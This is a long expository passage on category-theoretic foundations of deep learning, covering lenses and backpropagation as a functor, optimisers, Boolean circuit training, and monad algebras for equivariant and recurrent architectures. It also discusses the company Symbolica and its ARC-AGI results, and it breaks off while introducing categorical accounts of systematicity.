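In the salt plant, engineers could trace a fault by measuring what passed through each part's ports. A neural network is also made of parts, called layers, but during training engineers can directly measure the error only at the final output. Backpropagation calculates how each parameter affects that error, and gradient descent then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Category theorists describe this procedure with arrows that carry values forward and corrections back.

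### Parametric maps and lenses

A parametric map from A to B is a set P of parameters with a function f: P × A → B. A layer with one adjustable weight p is the map f(p, x) = px. Composing f with g: Q × B → C feeds the output of f into g and keeps both parameters:

(p, q, a) ↦ g(q, f(p, a)).

A lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) is a pair of functions, f: A → B and back_f: A × B′ → A′. The forward function produces an output. The backward function takes the original input and a correction to the output, and returns a correction to the input. Lenses compose by the rule

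forward: a ↦ g(f(a))

backward: (a, c′) ↦ back_f(a, back_g(f(a), c′)).

The correction c′ passes through g first, and g's backward function also needs the value f(a) from the forward run.

Every smooth function f has a reverse derivative R[f]. If f has one input and one output, R[f](a, b′) = f′(a)·b′. If it has several, the transposed matrix of partial derivatives takes the place of f′(a). The chain rule is then

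R[g∘f](a, c′) = R[f](a, R[g](f(a), c′)),

which is the backward rule for lenses with R in place of "back". So the assignment that sends f to the lens (f, R[f]) preserves composition. It also preserves identities, because the identity function has derivative 1 and returns corrections unchanged. It is therefore a functor from smooth functions to lenses. Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, extend it to parametric maps. The result is a parametric lens, which returns a correction for its parameters as well as one for its input.

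Other backward rules can fail to preserve composition. Programmers often clip gradients, for example by reducing any value above 1 to 1. Suppose y = 0.5x, z = 4y, and a correction of 1 arrives at z. If each layer clips its result, the second layer returns 1 instead of 4, and the first then returns 0.5. If the layers are first combined into z = 2x, the result is 2, which is clipped to 1. Each clipped layer is still a lens, but assigning a clipped lens to every function is not a functor.

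### Two layers by hand

Take the layers y = px and z = qy, with x = 2, p = 3 and q = 0.5. The target is 4 and the loss is half the squared error, ½(z − 4)². The forward run gives y = 6 and z = 3, so the loss is 0.5. Its derivative with respect to z is 3 − 4 = −1, which starts the backward run. The reverse derivatives of the layers are

layer 2: (q, y, z′) ↦ (y·z′, q·z′)

layer 1: (p, x, y′) ↦ (x·y′, p·y′).

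Layer 2 returns −6 for q and −0.5 for y. Layer 1 takes the −0.5 and returns −1 for p and −1.5 for x.

```
           p = 3   −1             q = 0.5   −6
             │      ^                │       ^
             v      │                v       │
x = 2 ──>┌────────────┐── 6 ────>┌─────────────┐── z = 3 ──>
         │  layer 1   │          │   layer 2   │
−1.5 <───└────────────┘<── −0.5 ─└─────────────┘<── −1 ─────
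```

Gradient descent with a step of 0.01 subtracts 0.01 times each gradient, so q becomes 0.56 and p becomes 3.01. The output is then 2 × 3.01 × 0.56, or about 3.37, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Only two numbers cross the boundary between the layers, 6 going forward and −0.5 coming back. Layer 1 does not need q, the target or the loss formula. Any other network that returned −0.5 on receiving 6 would cause the same change in p.

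The same rule covers shared weights, which image-recognition networks use to detect one shape in many places. A shared weight is a copied wire, and the reverse derivative of copying is addition. Suppose both layers use a single weight w = 1, again with x = 2 and target 4. Then y = z = 2, and the gradient for each copy of w is −4. Adding them gives a gradient of −8 for w, the same result as differentiating ½(2w² − 4)² directly.

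By associativity, the order in which one multiplies the derivatives does not affect the answer, but it can greatly affect the amount of computation. Shiebler, Gavranović and Wilson, in *Category Theory in Machine Learning*, describe Conal Elliott's account of automatic differentiation, in which the forward and reverse methods differ only in how they bracket the composite. For two layers, each with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, followed by a single loss, multiplying the derivative matrices from the loss backwards takes two million multiplications, while starting from the input takes just over a billion. In general, a function with m inputs and n outputs needs m forward passes or n reverse passes to compute all its derivatives (*Freely Generated Categorical Structures and Automatic Differentiation*, 2026), so a loss, which has n = 1, needs only one reverse pass. The same thesis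 extends compositional differentiation, with proofs of correctness, to programming languages with recursion and programs that may never finish.

### Backpropagation as a functor

Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, asked how to join two complete learning algorithms. Training data for a joined network consist of inputs a and final outputs c, so the first layer has no target of its own. Their solution is to make each learner supply one. A learner from A to B has

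- a set P of parameters;
- an implementation I: P × A → B, which computes the output;
- an update U: P × A × B → P, which takes an input and a target and returns new parameters;
- a request r: P × A × B → A, which returns a target for whatever comes before.

In a composite, the second learner's request becomes the first learner's target. Fong and colleagues prove that gradient descent respects this composition. Fix a step size ε > 0 and a differentiable error e(x, y) between an output x and a target y. For each fixed x, the derivative ∂e/∂x must be an invertible function of y from the real numbers to the real numbers. Let E be the sum of the errors over all outputs. Then there is a functor, which also preserves ⊗, from differentiable parametric maps to learners. It gives each map the update

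U(p, a, b) = p − ε·∇_p E

and a request that applies the inverse of the error's derivative to the gradient ∇_a E. One can therefore compose the layers first and then derive the learning algorithm, or derive an algorithm for each layer and then compose the algorithms. The new parameters are the same.

When the loss is half the squared error, a layer's request is its input minus the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. Layer 2's request is 6 − (−0.5) = 6.5. Layer 1 then trains on input 2 and target 6.5, and its weight becomes 3 − 0.01·(6 − 6.5)·2 = 3.01, as before.

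Invertibility is necessary because a target has to encode the gradient. The error ln cosh(x − y) is smooth, but its derivative, tanh(x − y), always lies between −1 and 1, so no target can represent a boundary gradient of −2. Cross-entropy, a common classification loss, also falls outside the theorem because its derivative is undefined at 0 and 1, although Fong and colleagues show how to define requests when outputs stay strictly between these values.

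"Backprop as Functor" interprets a request as a corrected input that would reduce the error, but the requested input can increase it. Layer 1 receives the input 2, and its request is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. With that input the network outputs 5.25, which is further from the target 4 than the original output 3. The gradient gives the right direction for the change, but the change is too large. The functor equation still holds, because it does not depend on whether requests reduce the error.

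Cruttwell and colleagues also point out an error in the theorem. Fong and colleagues treat two parametric maps as equal if a differentiable relabelling of the parameters turns one into the other. For example, let u = p/2 and write layer 1 as y = 2ux. At u = 1.5 this is the same function as before, but the gradient for u is −2, so a step size of 0.01 gives u = 1.52, or p = 3.04 instead of 3.01. The two descriptions compute the same outputs, but gradient descent updates them differently, so the functor is not well defined if they count as equal. Cruttwell and colleagues treat them as distinct and represent a change of parameters as a map between parametric maps.

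### Loss, learning rate and optimiser as lenses

In the version by Cruttwell and colleagues, the functor only adds the reverse derivative. The rest of the training procedure consists of further lenses:

1. The loss is a parametric map whose parameter is the target.
2. The learning rate is a lens that ends the chain. It takes the loss and sends back a number, usually the constant −ε.
3. The optimiser is a lens attached to the parameter wire. Its forward function passes p to the network, and its backward function takes p and the correction p′ to p + p′.

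In the example, the learning rate sends back −0.01. The loss multiplies it by z − 4 = −1 and returns 0.01. Layer 2 returns 0.06 for q and 0.005 for y, and layer 1 returns 0.01 for p. The optimiser adds these to the weights. The three accounts send different numbers back across the boundary, but they give the same update:

| Account | Forward | Back | New p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 6 | −0.5 | 3 − 0.01·2·(−0.5) = 3.01 |
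| Fong and colleagues | 6 | 6.5 | 3 − 0.01·2·(6 − 6.5) = 3.01 |
| Cruttwell and colleagues | 6 | 0.005 | 3 + 2·0.005 = 3.01 |

Since the last account never converts a gradient into a target, it needs no invertibility and includes cross-entropy.

More elaborate optimisers keep a state. In the momentum method, the state s is the previous change to the parameter. The new change is s′ = γs + p′, with γ between 0 and 1, and the new parameter is p + s′. (The paper has −γs, which would reverse the previous change instead of continuing it.) With γ = 0.9, the second step of the example brings the output to 3.95, compared with 3.61 for plain gradient descent. Nesterov's variant also changes the forward function, so the network runs with p + γs, the point the parameter is already moving towards. Adagrad and Adam, which adapt the step for each parameter, fit the same definition.

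We can also put an optimiser on the input wire. If we discard the corrections to the weights and add the correction 0.015 to x, the input becomes 2.015 and the output 3.0225. Deep dreaming repeats this step on an image, for example changing a picture of a landscape until the network classifies it as a cat.

The equations serve as a specification for software. Cruttwell and colleagues wrote a Python library in which composing layers also composes their derivatives, and used it to train a handwritten-digit classifier about as accurate as the same model in Keras. This confirms that the construction is correct, but the construction does not improve accuracy.

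*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the two directions of the lens to compare ways of adapting a large model by adjusting few parameters. The forward direction describes which weights a method can reach, and the backward direction describes how it moves among them. For the relabelled weight p = 2u, whose derivative is 2, training u with a learning rate of 0.01 moves p by 2 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.04 times its gradient, whereas training p directly at the same rate would move it by 0.01 times its gradient. Two methods that can reach the same weights may therefore train differently.

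### Training Boolean circuits

These lenses need only a category in which arrows can be added and have reverse derivatives that obey the chain rule and a few other laws, so they don't require real numbers. In *Reverse Derivative Ascent*, Wilson and Zanasi (2021) train circuits that compute with bits, where addition is "exclusive or" (1 + 1 = 0) and multiplication is "and". They train the circuit directly, whereas engineers often train a network with real numbers and then convert it to a circuit that runs faster.

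Consider a table with one entry for each value of an input bit x:

output = θ₀ + (θ₀ + θ₁)·x.

This equals θ₀ if x = 0 and θ₁ if x = 1. Suppose both entries start at 0 and the circuit should learn "not". For x = 0 the target is 1 and the output is 0, so the error is 0 + 1 = 1. The derivatives with respect to θ₀ and θ₁ are 1 + x = 1 and x = 0, so θ₀ flips to 1 and θ₁ stays at 0. For x = 1 the output matches the target of 0, so neither entry changes. In Cruttwell and colleagues' terms, the loss is the exclusive or of output and target, the learning rate passes it back unchanged, and the optimiser adds the correction to the parameter.

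On bits, the chain rule can give different derivatives for circuits that compute the same function. A circuit that copies x and applies "and" to the copies computes x·x = x, the same as a bare wire. But the derivative of x² is 2x, which is 0 modulo 2, while the derivative of x is 1. Wilson and Zanasi therefore differentiate only "safe" circuits, in which no "and" gate receives two signals that depend on the same input. Every circuit has a safe equivalent. But safety is not compositional, since copying and a single "and" gate are each safe while the two in sequence are not. The functor to lenses exists for polynomials, where x² and x are different arrows, but not for Boolean functions.

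Wilson and Zanasi tested the method on small problems:

| Task | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two species of iris | table with 16 entries | 98.0% |
| Three species of iris | table with 16 entries per output bit | 73.3% |
| Handwritten 0s and 1s | mask of 784 bits | 99.2% |

They rounded each of the four flower measurements to "high" or "low", which discards most of the information that separates the second and third species. The digit model compares an image with a learned mask. They trained it with a slower method, which computes the derivative by flipping each parameter in turn and rerunning the circuit, so this result supports the update rule but does not test the compositional derivative. They left classifying all ten digits to later work.

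The method can also fail on a simple circuit. Let the output be θ₁ + θ₂, with both parameters 0 and target 1. Each derivative is 1, so both bits flip and the output is 1 + 1 = 0. The next step flips both back, and the cycle repeats forever. With real numbers a smaller learning rate would help, but a bit cannot change by less than a flip. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) still describes such settings as promising, since they may match the limits of computer arithmetic better than real numbers do.

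### Learners run in reverse

Riley (2025), in *Learners are Almost Free Compact Closed*, relaxes the condition under which two learners count as the same and finds a symmetry between their two directions. Every learner has a dual, which takes targets as input and outputs requests. The dual of layer 1 stores the weight 3 and the input 2. Given the target 6.5, it outputs the request 3.5. If the next input is 5, it updates the weight to 3.01, stores the 5 and returns 3.01 × 5 = 15.05.

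In a compact closed category, one can bend a wire in a string diagram backwards and forwards and then pull it straight without changing the result. Learners have the bends, but pulling the wire straight changes the result. A wire bent twice stores each value and releases it one step later, so the inputs 5, 7, 2 come out as the initial value, 5, 7. Riley proves that if we declare the bent and straight wires equal, we get the free compact closed category on the original category, which adds duals and only the equations they require. This makes diagrams easier to manipulate, but it treats a delay as equal to no delay. This distinction matters for training, because an update based on the previous example differs from one based on the present example. Riley leaves open Spivak's question about what the dual of a neuron means.

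### Gradient descent and mechanics

Spivak's *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) describes training and mechanics in one framework. Its arrows, called smooth adaptive arrangements, join boxes through lenses. Each arrow has a space of parameters and a potential, a function whose slope drives the changes. A response converts slopes into movement, as the learning rate does in training and the inverse mass does in mechanics. Two functors turn such an arrangement into a system that moves in steps. One gives a system that stores only positions, and the other gives one that also stores momenta.

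Fix q = 0.5 and x = 2 in the two-layer network. The output then equals p, and the potential is U(p) = ½(p − 4)². With a response of 0.25, the two functors give

position only: p ↦ p − 0.25·U′(p)

position and momentum: p ↦ p + 0.25·m, then m ↦ m − U′(p).

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 3 | 3.25 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 3.68 | 3.76 |
| Position and momentum | 3 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.69 | 4.20 | 4.67 |

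The first system is gradient descent and settles at 4. The second behaves like a mass on a spring, passing 4, reaching about 5 and swinging back. After a first step at rest, it is the momentum method with γ = 1, without friction. Spivak observes that the squared loss is a spring tying the prediction to its target. For a network of masses joined by springs, the same arrangement gives the wave equation under one functor and the heat equation under the other.

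Changing the potential or the response gives other known methods. With a potential of ½c·p² on a layer's own weight, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − εc, which is weight decay. A response equal to the inverse of the second derivative gives Newton's method. Spivak's definitions are precise enough that the AI model Claude turned them into a program that reproduces the paper's main examples.

Optimization problems can also share variables instead of using one another's outputs as inputs. *Generalized Gradient Descent is a Hypergraph Functor* (2024) proves that gradient descent respects this kind of composition too. For example, the objectives ½(x − 1)² and ½(x − 3)² have descent directions 1 − x and 3 − x. Adding these gives 4 − 2x, the descent direction of the combined objective, which has its minimum at x = 2.

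### Convergence, generalisation and architecture

The theorem of Fong and colleagues holds for any positive step size, even one that increases the loss. With a step of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the two-layer example moves to q = 1.1 and p = 3.1. The output rises from 3 to 6.82 and the loss from 0.5 to 3.98, but the layers still compose exactly. Fong and colleagues do not require learners to approach the function they are learning, and Shiebler and colleagues report little categorical work on convergence.

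*Generalized Optimization* (2021) shows that if an optimiser respects a linear change of parameters, then runs in the old and new parameters correspond at every step, so both converge at the same rate or neither converges. Newton's method respects every invertible linear change. In the example with q fixed, it moves p to 4 in one step, and it moves u = p/2 to 2, which is the same point. Gradient descent respects only rotations and reflections, which is why halving the weight led to 3.04 instead of 3.01. The result does not establish whether either run converges.

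Convergence on the training data would still not determine a network's outputs on new inputs. The training example "2 gives 4" fits the functions 2x, x + 2 and x², which give 6, 5 and 9 at x = 3. The two-layer network can only learn a multiple of x, so it would output 6 whatever the right answer was. In the Boolean table for irises, an entry changes only when a flower with that pattern of measurements appears in training, so the table returns its starting value for any other pattern. Both models satisfy the chain rule exactly, but that rule does not determine their outputs on new inputs.

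The functor treats all differentiable parametric maps alike, so it gives no reason to prefer two layers to three, or one width to another. Fong and colleagues call the usual ways of choosing the number and size of layers "rather ad hoc". They propose using maps between learners to compare architectures, for example when a network grows by a layer, but give no rule for choosing an architecture. Deciding which architectures respect the structure of a problem requires other information, such as the symmetries of the data.

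## Network architectures as algebra homomorphisms

The two-layer network in the previous section can learn only multiples of its input. Every architecture, meaning the choice of layers and which weights they share, limits what a network can compute, and these limits should suit the problem. For example, a network that marks the cats in a photograph should move its marks when the cats move.

In *Position*, Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (ICML 2024) distinguish two ways of describing an architecture. A top-down description gives a constraint, such as "shifting the picture shifts the output". A bottom-up description lists the operations a computer performs, as a PyTorch or JAX program does. It is hard to tell whether a program obeys a constraint, and a constraint does not specify how to program it. Geometric deep learning, one of the most successful top-down approaches, derives layers by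 solving equations for the symmetries of the data. However, programmers can solve these equations only for some symmetries, and many useful operations are not symmetries because they are irreversible. Finding the shortest path through a graph, for instance, discards the other paths. Gavranović and colleagues propose one kind of equation that covers both symmetries and irreversible operations and also leads to programs.

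### Monads, algebras and homomorphisms

Suppose we have a two-pixel image and two instructions, "stay" and "swap". For any set X, let M(X) be the set of pairs of an instruction and an element of X. The pair (swap, x) is x with an instruction attached but not yet carried out. M is a functor, since any function f: X → Y gives a function M(f) that applies f to the element and keeps the instruction.

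A monad is a functor M from a category to itself with two natural transformations, η_X: X → M(X) and μ_X: M(M(X)) → M(X). For example, M(X) can be the set of elements of X paired with an instruction, "stay" or "swap". Then η attaches "stay" to an element, and μ merges two attached instructions into one, so "swap" and "swap" become "stay". The monad laws require that attaching "stay" and then merging changes nothing, and that three instructions merge to the same result whichever adjacent two merge first.

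An algebra for M is an object A with an arrow act_A: M(A) → A that obeys two laws:

act_A∘η_A = id_A

act_A∘M(act_A) = act_A∘μ_A.

For pixels, act_A carries out the instruction, so it takes (swap, (3, 5)) to (5, 3). By the first law, "stay" has no effect. By the second, carrying out two instructions in turn gives the same result as merging them and carrying out the merged instruction.

An algebra homomorphism from A to B is an arrow f: A → B that makes this square commute:

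```
M(A) ──M(f)──> M(B)
 │              │
act_A         act_B
 v              v
 A ─────f─────> B
```

Starting from an instruction g and an element x, the route down and then right gives f(g·x), where g·x is the result of carrying out g on x. The other route gives g·f(x). The square therefore commutes when

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every g and x. Researchers call such a function equivariant. "Stay" and "swap" form a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo, and any other group gives a monad in the same way. Gavranović and colleagues conclude that the layers of geometric deep learning are the homomorphisms for monads of this form.

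The construction also works for operations that have no inverse. If the instructions are advances by n hours, the 12-hour clock and the three-colour lamp are algebras, and the map h ↦ h mod 3 is a homomorphism from the clock to the lamp. For monads of this kind, an algebra is a functor from a one-object category to sets, and a homomorphism is a natural transformation.

### Two pixels

Suppose a layer is a matrix with four weights:

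f(x₁, x₂) = (a·x₁ + b·x₂, c·x₁ + d·x₂).

Swapping the pixels first and then applying f gives (b·x₁ + a·x₂, d·x₁ + c·x₂). Applying f first and then swapping gives (c·x₁ + d·x₂, a·x₁ + b·x₂). These agree for all inputs only if c = b and d = a, so the matrix must be

[[a, b], [b, a]].

The constraint determines which of the four weights are equal and leaves only two, a and b, for a program to store. With a = 2 and b = 1, the input (3, 5) gives (11, 13), and the swapped input (5, 3) gives (13, 11).

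If the pixels lie on a ring and the operations are shifts, three pixels need the matrix

[[a, b, c], [c, a, b], [b, c, a]],

in which each row repeats the one above, shifted by one place. This is a convolution, the standard layer of image-recognition networks. For a thousand pixels, the constraint leaves a thousand of a million weights. If a layer must instead commute with every rearrangement of the pixels, only two weights remain for any number of pixels, one for the diagonal and one for all the other entries. Convolutions in practice also set most weights to zero so that each output depends only on nearby pixels, but shift symmetry does not require this.

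A layer can also ignore the swap, so that f(g·x) = f(x). This property, invariance, is equivariance with an output on which "swap" does nothing. It requires a = b and c = d, so the inputs (3, 5) and (5, 3) both give (8a, 8c). (Gavranović and colleagues write that the two output pixels are then the same, but they differ unless a = c.)

Equivariant layers compose into equivariant networks because homomorphisms compose. Applying a function such as max(0, x) to each pixel separately also commutes with swapping pixels, so engineers can place such functions between the layers. Researchers in geometric deep learning seldom explain why one of these functions should work better than another, which is one reason Gavranović and colleagues look beyond single linear layers.

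### Recurrent networks as folds over lists

Attaching an item to a list is not a symmetry, because undoing it means removing the newest item, and an empty list has no item to remove. Gavranović and colleagues therefore also use algebras for a functor without the structure of a monad. Let A be a set of possible inputs, and let F(X) contain all pairs (h, s) of an input h and an element s of X, plus one extra element, "nothing". An algebra for F is any function from F(X) to X, with no further conditions. It consists of a starting value r₀ in X, assigned to "nothing", and a rule r₁ that turns an input and an element of X into a new element of X.

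Lists form one such algebra, with the empty list as the starting value and "put h at the front of the list" as the rule. A homomorphism f from lists to any other algebra has to satisfy

f(empty) = r₀

f(h in front of t) = r₁(h, f(t)).

The first equation determines f for the empty list, and the second determines it for each longer list from a shorter one, so there is exactly one homomorphism. Functional programmers call it a fold. If X is the set of a network's hidden states and r₁ computes the next state from an input and the current state, the fold is a recurrent network. Let r₀ = 0 and r₁(h, s) = h + 0.5s, and suppose the inputs arrive in the order 6, 2, 4, with each new input added to the front of the list.

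| List | Calculation | State |
|---|---|---|
| empty | r₀ | 0 |
| [6] | 6 + 0.5·0 | 6 |
| [2, 6] | 2 + 0.5·6 | 5 |
| [4, 2, 6] | 4 + 0.5·5 | 6.5 |

The two equations constrain f, and a computer can also run them as a program, so the top-down and bottom-up descriptions coincide in this example.

Other functors give other kinds of network. If F(X) consists of labels and pairs of elements of X, its algebras lead to folds over binary trees, which are recursive networks that can follow the parse tree of a sentence. Reversing the arrow, from F(X) → X to X → F(X), gives a coalgebra, which suits processes that may never stop. For example, if a state x produces the output 3x and the next state 0.5x, the outputs are 3x, 1.5x, 0.75x and so on. A linear layer from one number to an infinite sequence would normally need infinitely many weights, but the homomorphism condition leaves only two, here 3 and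 0.5.

*Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025) extends this approach to transformers. It keeps the homomorphism equation but replaces the group's monad with one built from the pattern of self-attention, the operation that updates a transformer's representation of each word using the other words.

### Why the steps share their weights

A trained recurrent network has weights, so its rule is a parametric map, such as r₁(p, h, s) = u·h + w·s with p = (u, w). Composing parametric maps keeps each map's parameters separate, so three steps have six weights. Engineers normally use the same u and w at every step, and Gavranović and colleagues wanted a formal criterion for when this is correct.

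Let run(p, L, s) be the state that a network with weights p reaches when it starts in state s and reads the inputs L in order. The second algebra law requires that reading a sequence in two pieces gives the same result as reading it whole:

run(p₂, L₂, run(p₁, L₁, s)) = run(p, L₁ followed by L₂, s).

The left side has two sets of weights and the right side has one, so they are different parametric maps. Comparing them requires a function Δ that turns p into the pair (p₁, p₂). The first law similarly requires a function that discards p, because reading no inputs uses no weights. In a lax algebra, such comparisons replace the equations, as they do in a lax functor.

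Gavranović and colleagues prove that the laws for lax algebras make Δ obey the rules for copying, so discarding either half of Δ(p) must give back p. For ordinary sets of weights, with Δ(p) = (p₁, p₂), this means p₁ = p₂ = p, so both pieces of the network must use the same weights. During training, backpropagation adds the gradients from all the copies, as it does for any copied wire.

A network with separate weights for each position does not satisfy the law. Suppose u is always 1, and w is 0.5 at the first two positions and 1 at the third. Reading 6, 2, 4 gives the states 6, 5 and 9. If the network instead reads 6 and 2, then reads 4 as a new sequence starting from state 5, it uses the first position's weight again and ends at 4 + 0.5·5 = 6.5. Such a network may still be useful, for example if every sequence has the same length, but it is not a lax algebra.

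The theorem applies to the complete network, which reads sequences of any length. For a general functor F, Gavranović and colleagues only conjecture that lax algebras for single cells correspond exactly to lax algebras for complete networks.

### Descriptions that computers can use

Two papers from April 2026 make parts of this framework concrete. The first deals with programs and the second with logic.

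Abbott and Zardini (2026), in *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms*, define a category for the operations on arrays of numbers that make up a network. Their main concern is broadcasting, the extension of an operation to further dimensions of an array. For example, the softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each number and dividing by the total. For a table, one must also know whether it acts on rows or columns:

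| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, ln 3 | 0, 0 |
| Softmax of each row | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Softmax of each column | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.25 |

Both versions take a 2×2 table to a 2×2 table, so the usual notation for inputs and outputs does not distinguish them. In Abbott and Zardini's category, every arrow records which dimensions an operation acts on and which it is repeated over. Each expression also shows how it was built, as "3 + 2" shows an addition and "5" does not. Computing a property from the expression must give the same result as interpreting the expression first and then computing the property mathematically. This requirement is another commuting square.

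They implemented the category in Python and TypeScript. The software draws an architecture as a diagram and translates it into PyTorch, and they used it to describe all of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. Their practical aim is faster algorithms. FlashAttention computes exactly the same function as the original attention algorithm, but faster, and it appeared five years later. In earlier work, Abbott and Zardini derived it step by step from diagrams that show the broadcasting. Deriving such algorithms automatically is still a goal, and the framework describes architectures that engineers have already chosen.

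Pugh, Grundy and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors*, treat an architecture as a logical theory and its networks as the theory's models. They use coherent logic, whose formulas combine statements with "and", "or" and "there exists". Each theory corresponds to a category G, and a model is a functor from G to sets that preserves the logical structure. A second functor maps a category describing input-output tables into G. Composing this functor with a network gives the network's input-output table, much as composition filled the auditor's tables from the salt plant's database.

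Pugh and colleagues prove that this works for all dense feed-forward networks over floating-point numbers, in which each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. A second theorem covers networks in which some weights are fixed or equal, including convolutional ones. For the two pixels, one would add the equations d = a and c = b to the theory of all 2×2 layers. On this view, an architecture is a hypothesis about the structure of the data, and training extends a dataset to a model of a more constrained theory. The proofs do not cover training, because selecting the network with the smallest error requires comparing better and worse fits, and the only arrows between models in the paper's setting are isomorphisms. Pugh and colleagues leave this to future work.

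Gavranović (2026), also lead author on the 2024 paper, writes in *TensorType* that practical implementations of the programme remain confined to frameworks such as PyTorch, in languages that check types only when a program runs. *TensorType* uses a language that checks types before the program runs.

### Does a theory of every architecture favour any of them?

The full title of the 2024 paper calls categorical deep learning a theory "of All Architectures". One objection, which the mathematics supports, is that such a theory gives no reason to choose one architecture over another. If the group contains only "stay", M(X) is X with a constant label, and the homomorphism condition becomes f(x) = f(x). Every function between any two sets is then a homomorphism, and all four weights of the two-pixel layer remain free. The statement that a network is an algebra homomorphism for some monad therefore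 excludes nothing, and neither does the claim that some functor leads from the world to a model.

Gavranović and colleagues accept that their results depend on choosing the right category, and compare this to choosing the symmetry group in geometric deep learning. The comparison is fair up to a point, since once a designer has chosen shifts as the group, the equation leaves only a thousand of the million weights in the earlier example free. But the choice requires knowledge of the problem and can be wrong. A digit classifier that is invariant under half-turns must give 6 and 9 the same label. A swap-equivariant layer cannot learn to copy the left pixel to both outputs, because the matrix that does this, [[1, 0], [1, 0]], is not swap-equivariant.

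The theory constrains some parts of an architecture much more than others. For lists, it requires the same rule at every step but allows r₁ to be any function. It therefore does not distinguish a simple recurrent cell from a long short-term memory cell, which engineers designed to retain information over many steps. The architectures the paper derives were already in use. Convolutional networks go back to the early 1980s, and the transformer dates from 2017. Gavranović and colleagues hope for new ones, such as networks that can learn only functions of the correct type or that produce verifiably correct code, but do not build any.

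*Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) also calls categorical deep learning "typically descriptive" and offers algorithms that derive architectures from logical specifications. Its monads build every formula that logical connectives can form from variables such as p and q, and the algebras of these monads are the models of a logical theory. Someone still has to supply the specification, and the paper notes that the choice of monad determines the inductive bias. Only experiments can test whether that bias helps a network on new data.

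### Symbolica

Symbolica, founded in 2022 by George Morgan, a former engineer on Tesla's self-driving systems, has tried to turn the theory into products. Baez (2024), in *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists*, wrote that it was started to improve machine learning with category theory. Lessard and Gavranović, who then led its research, gave a different history. They said the company, with $2 million of initial funding, first tried to make learning more efficient by rewriting hypergraphs (graphs whose edges can join more than two points), but abandoned the approach as unviable. It turned to categorical deep learning about five months before their statement, while Gavranović was finishing a doctoral thesis on the subject and the two were starting the 2024 paper with researchers at Google DeepMind.

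Symbolica then raised $31 million. Lessard and Gavranović attributed the funding partly to progress on the theory and partly to a separate model that generated text without predicting it one piece at a time. They planned to merge the two lines of work. Morgan told VentureBeat that the company was building "a description of how to generate architectures" instead of a model. *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, an online forum discussion, quotes the company's promise of models that would learn algebraic structure and be "explainable and verifiable".

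According to Baez's *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), Morgan hired more category theorists, including Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani, but still preferred hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, Morgan fired some of the category theorists and another resigned. Baez knows many people in the field, but those involved have signed nondisclosure agreements, so they have given no public account to check this against.

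Symbolica still makes ambitious claims for the theory. Its web page *Neural + Symbolic* describes a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" for writing provably correct programs, but says that the company has not yet solved the problem and that success "is not guaranteed". For the company's first steps, the page refers readers to Agentica, a product for building AI agents. Every post on Symbolica's blog from December 2025 to March 2026 is about Agentica, and none presents the architecture.

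Agentica gives a language model a Python session in which it can write and run code, keep objects in memory and pass subtasks to other agents. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports its scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples:

| Language model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle alone | Cost per puzzle with Agentica |
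|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |

The figure for GPT-5.2 on its own covers 107 of the 120 puzzles; on all 120 it scored 53.33%. The agent is 350 lines of Python. In March 2026, Symbolica also reported 36.08% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Opus 4.6 on its own scored 0.2%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for a newer model whose only aid was its own notes, though on a different set of games.

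These results support letting language models run code and divide up their work. They do not test categorical deep learning, because the networks that solve the puzzles come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Symbolica's home page, *Intelligence, Redefined*, connects Agentica to category theory through "types and composition", which every typed programming language has. The post on ARC-AGI-2 does not mention monads, algebras or homomorphisms. Nothing Symbolica has published about Agentica shows that the product uses the theory of the 2024 paper.

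## Whether built-in composition helps networks generalise

A network that is an algebra homomorphism respects its algebra's operations on every input, including combinations that never occurred in training. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Cognitive scientists argued over whether neural networks could have this ability long before anyone described networks with category theory.

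### Systematicity

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that human thought is systematic, so that someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In the stricter wording of *Why Are There Failures of Systematicity?*, a person has one capacity if and only if they have the others with the same structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by mental symbols that combine according to rules, which the neural networks of the time lacked. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, describes their challenge as a dilemma in which network theories either cannot explain systematicity, and so fail as theories of the mind, or explain it by implementing a language of symbols, and so offer no alternative to that language.

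Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, reply that symbols don't explain systematicity either. One grammar might have a single sentence rule, "agent loves patient", and let either John or Mary fill each place, which produces all four sentences. Another might have one rule for sentences in which John loves someone and another for "Mary loves Mary". It also uses symbols, but it cannot produce "Mary loves John". So something other than the use of symbols has to exclude the second grammar.

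Phillips and Wilson exclude it with the categorical definition of a product. A product of A and P is an object A×P with arrows p₁ to A and p₂ to P. For any object Z with arrows f: Z → A and g: Z → P, there must be exactly one arrow u: Z → A×P such that

p₁∘u = f and p₂∘u = g.

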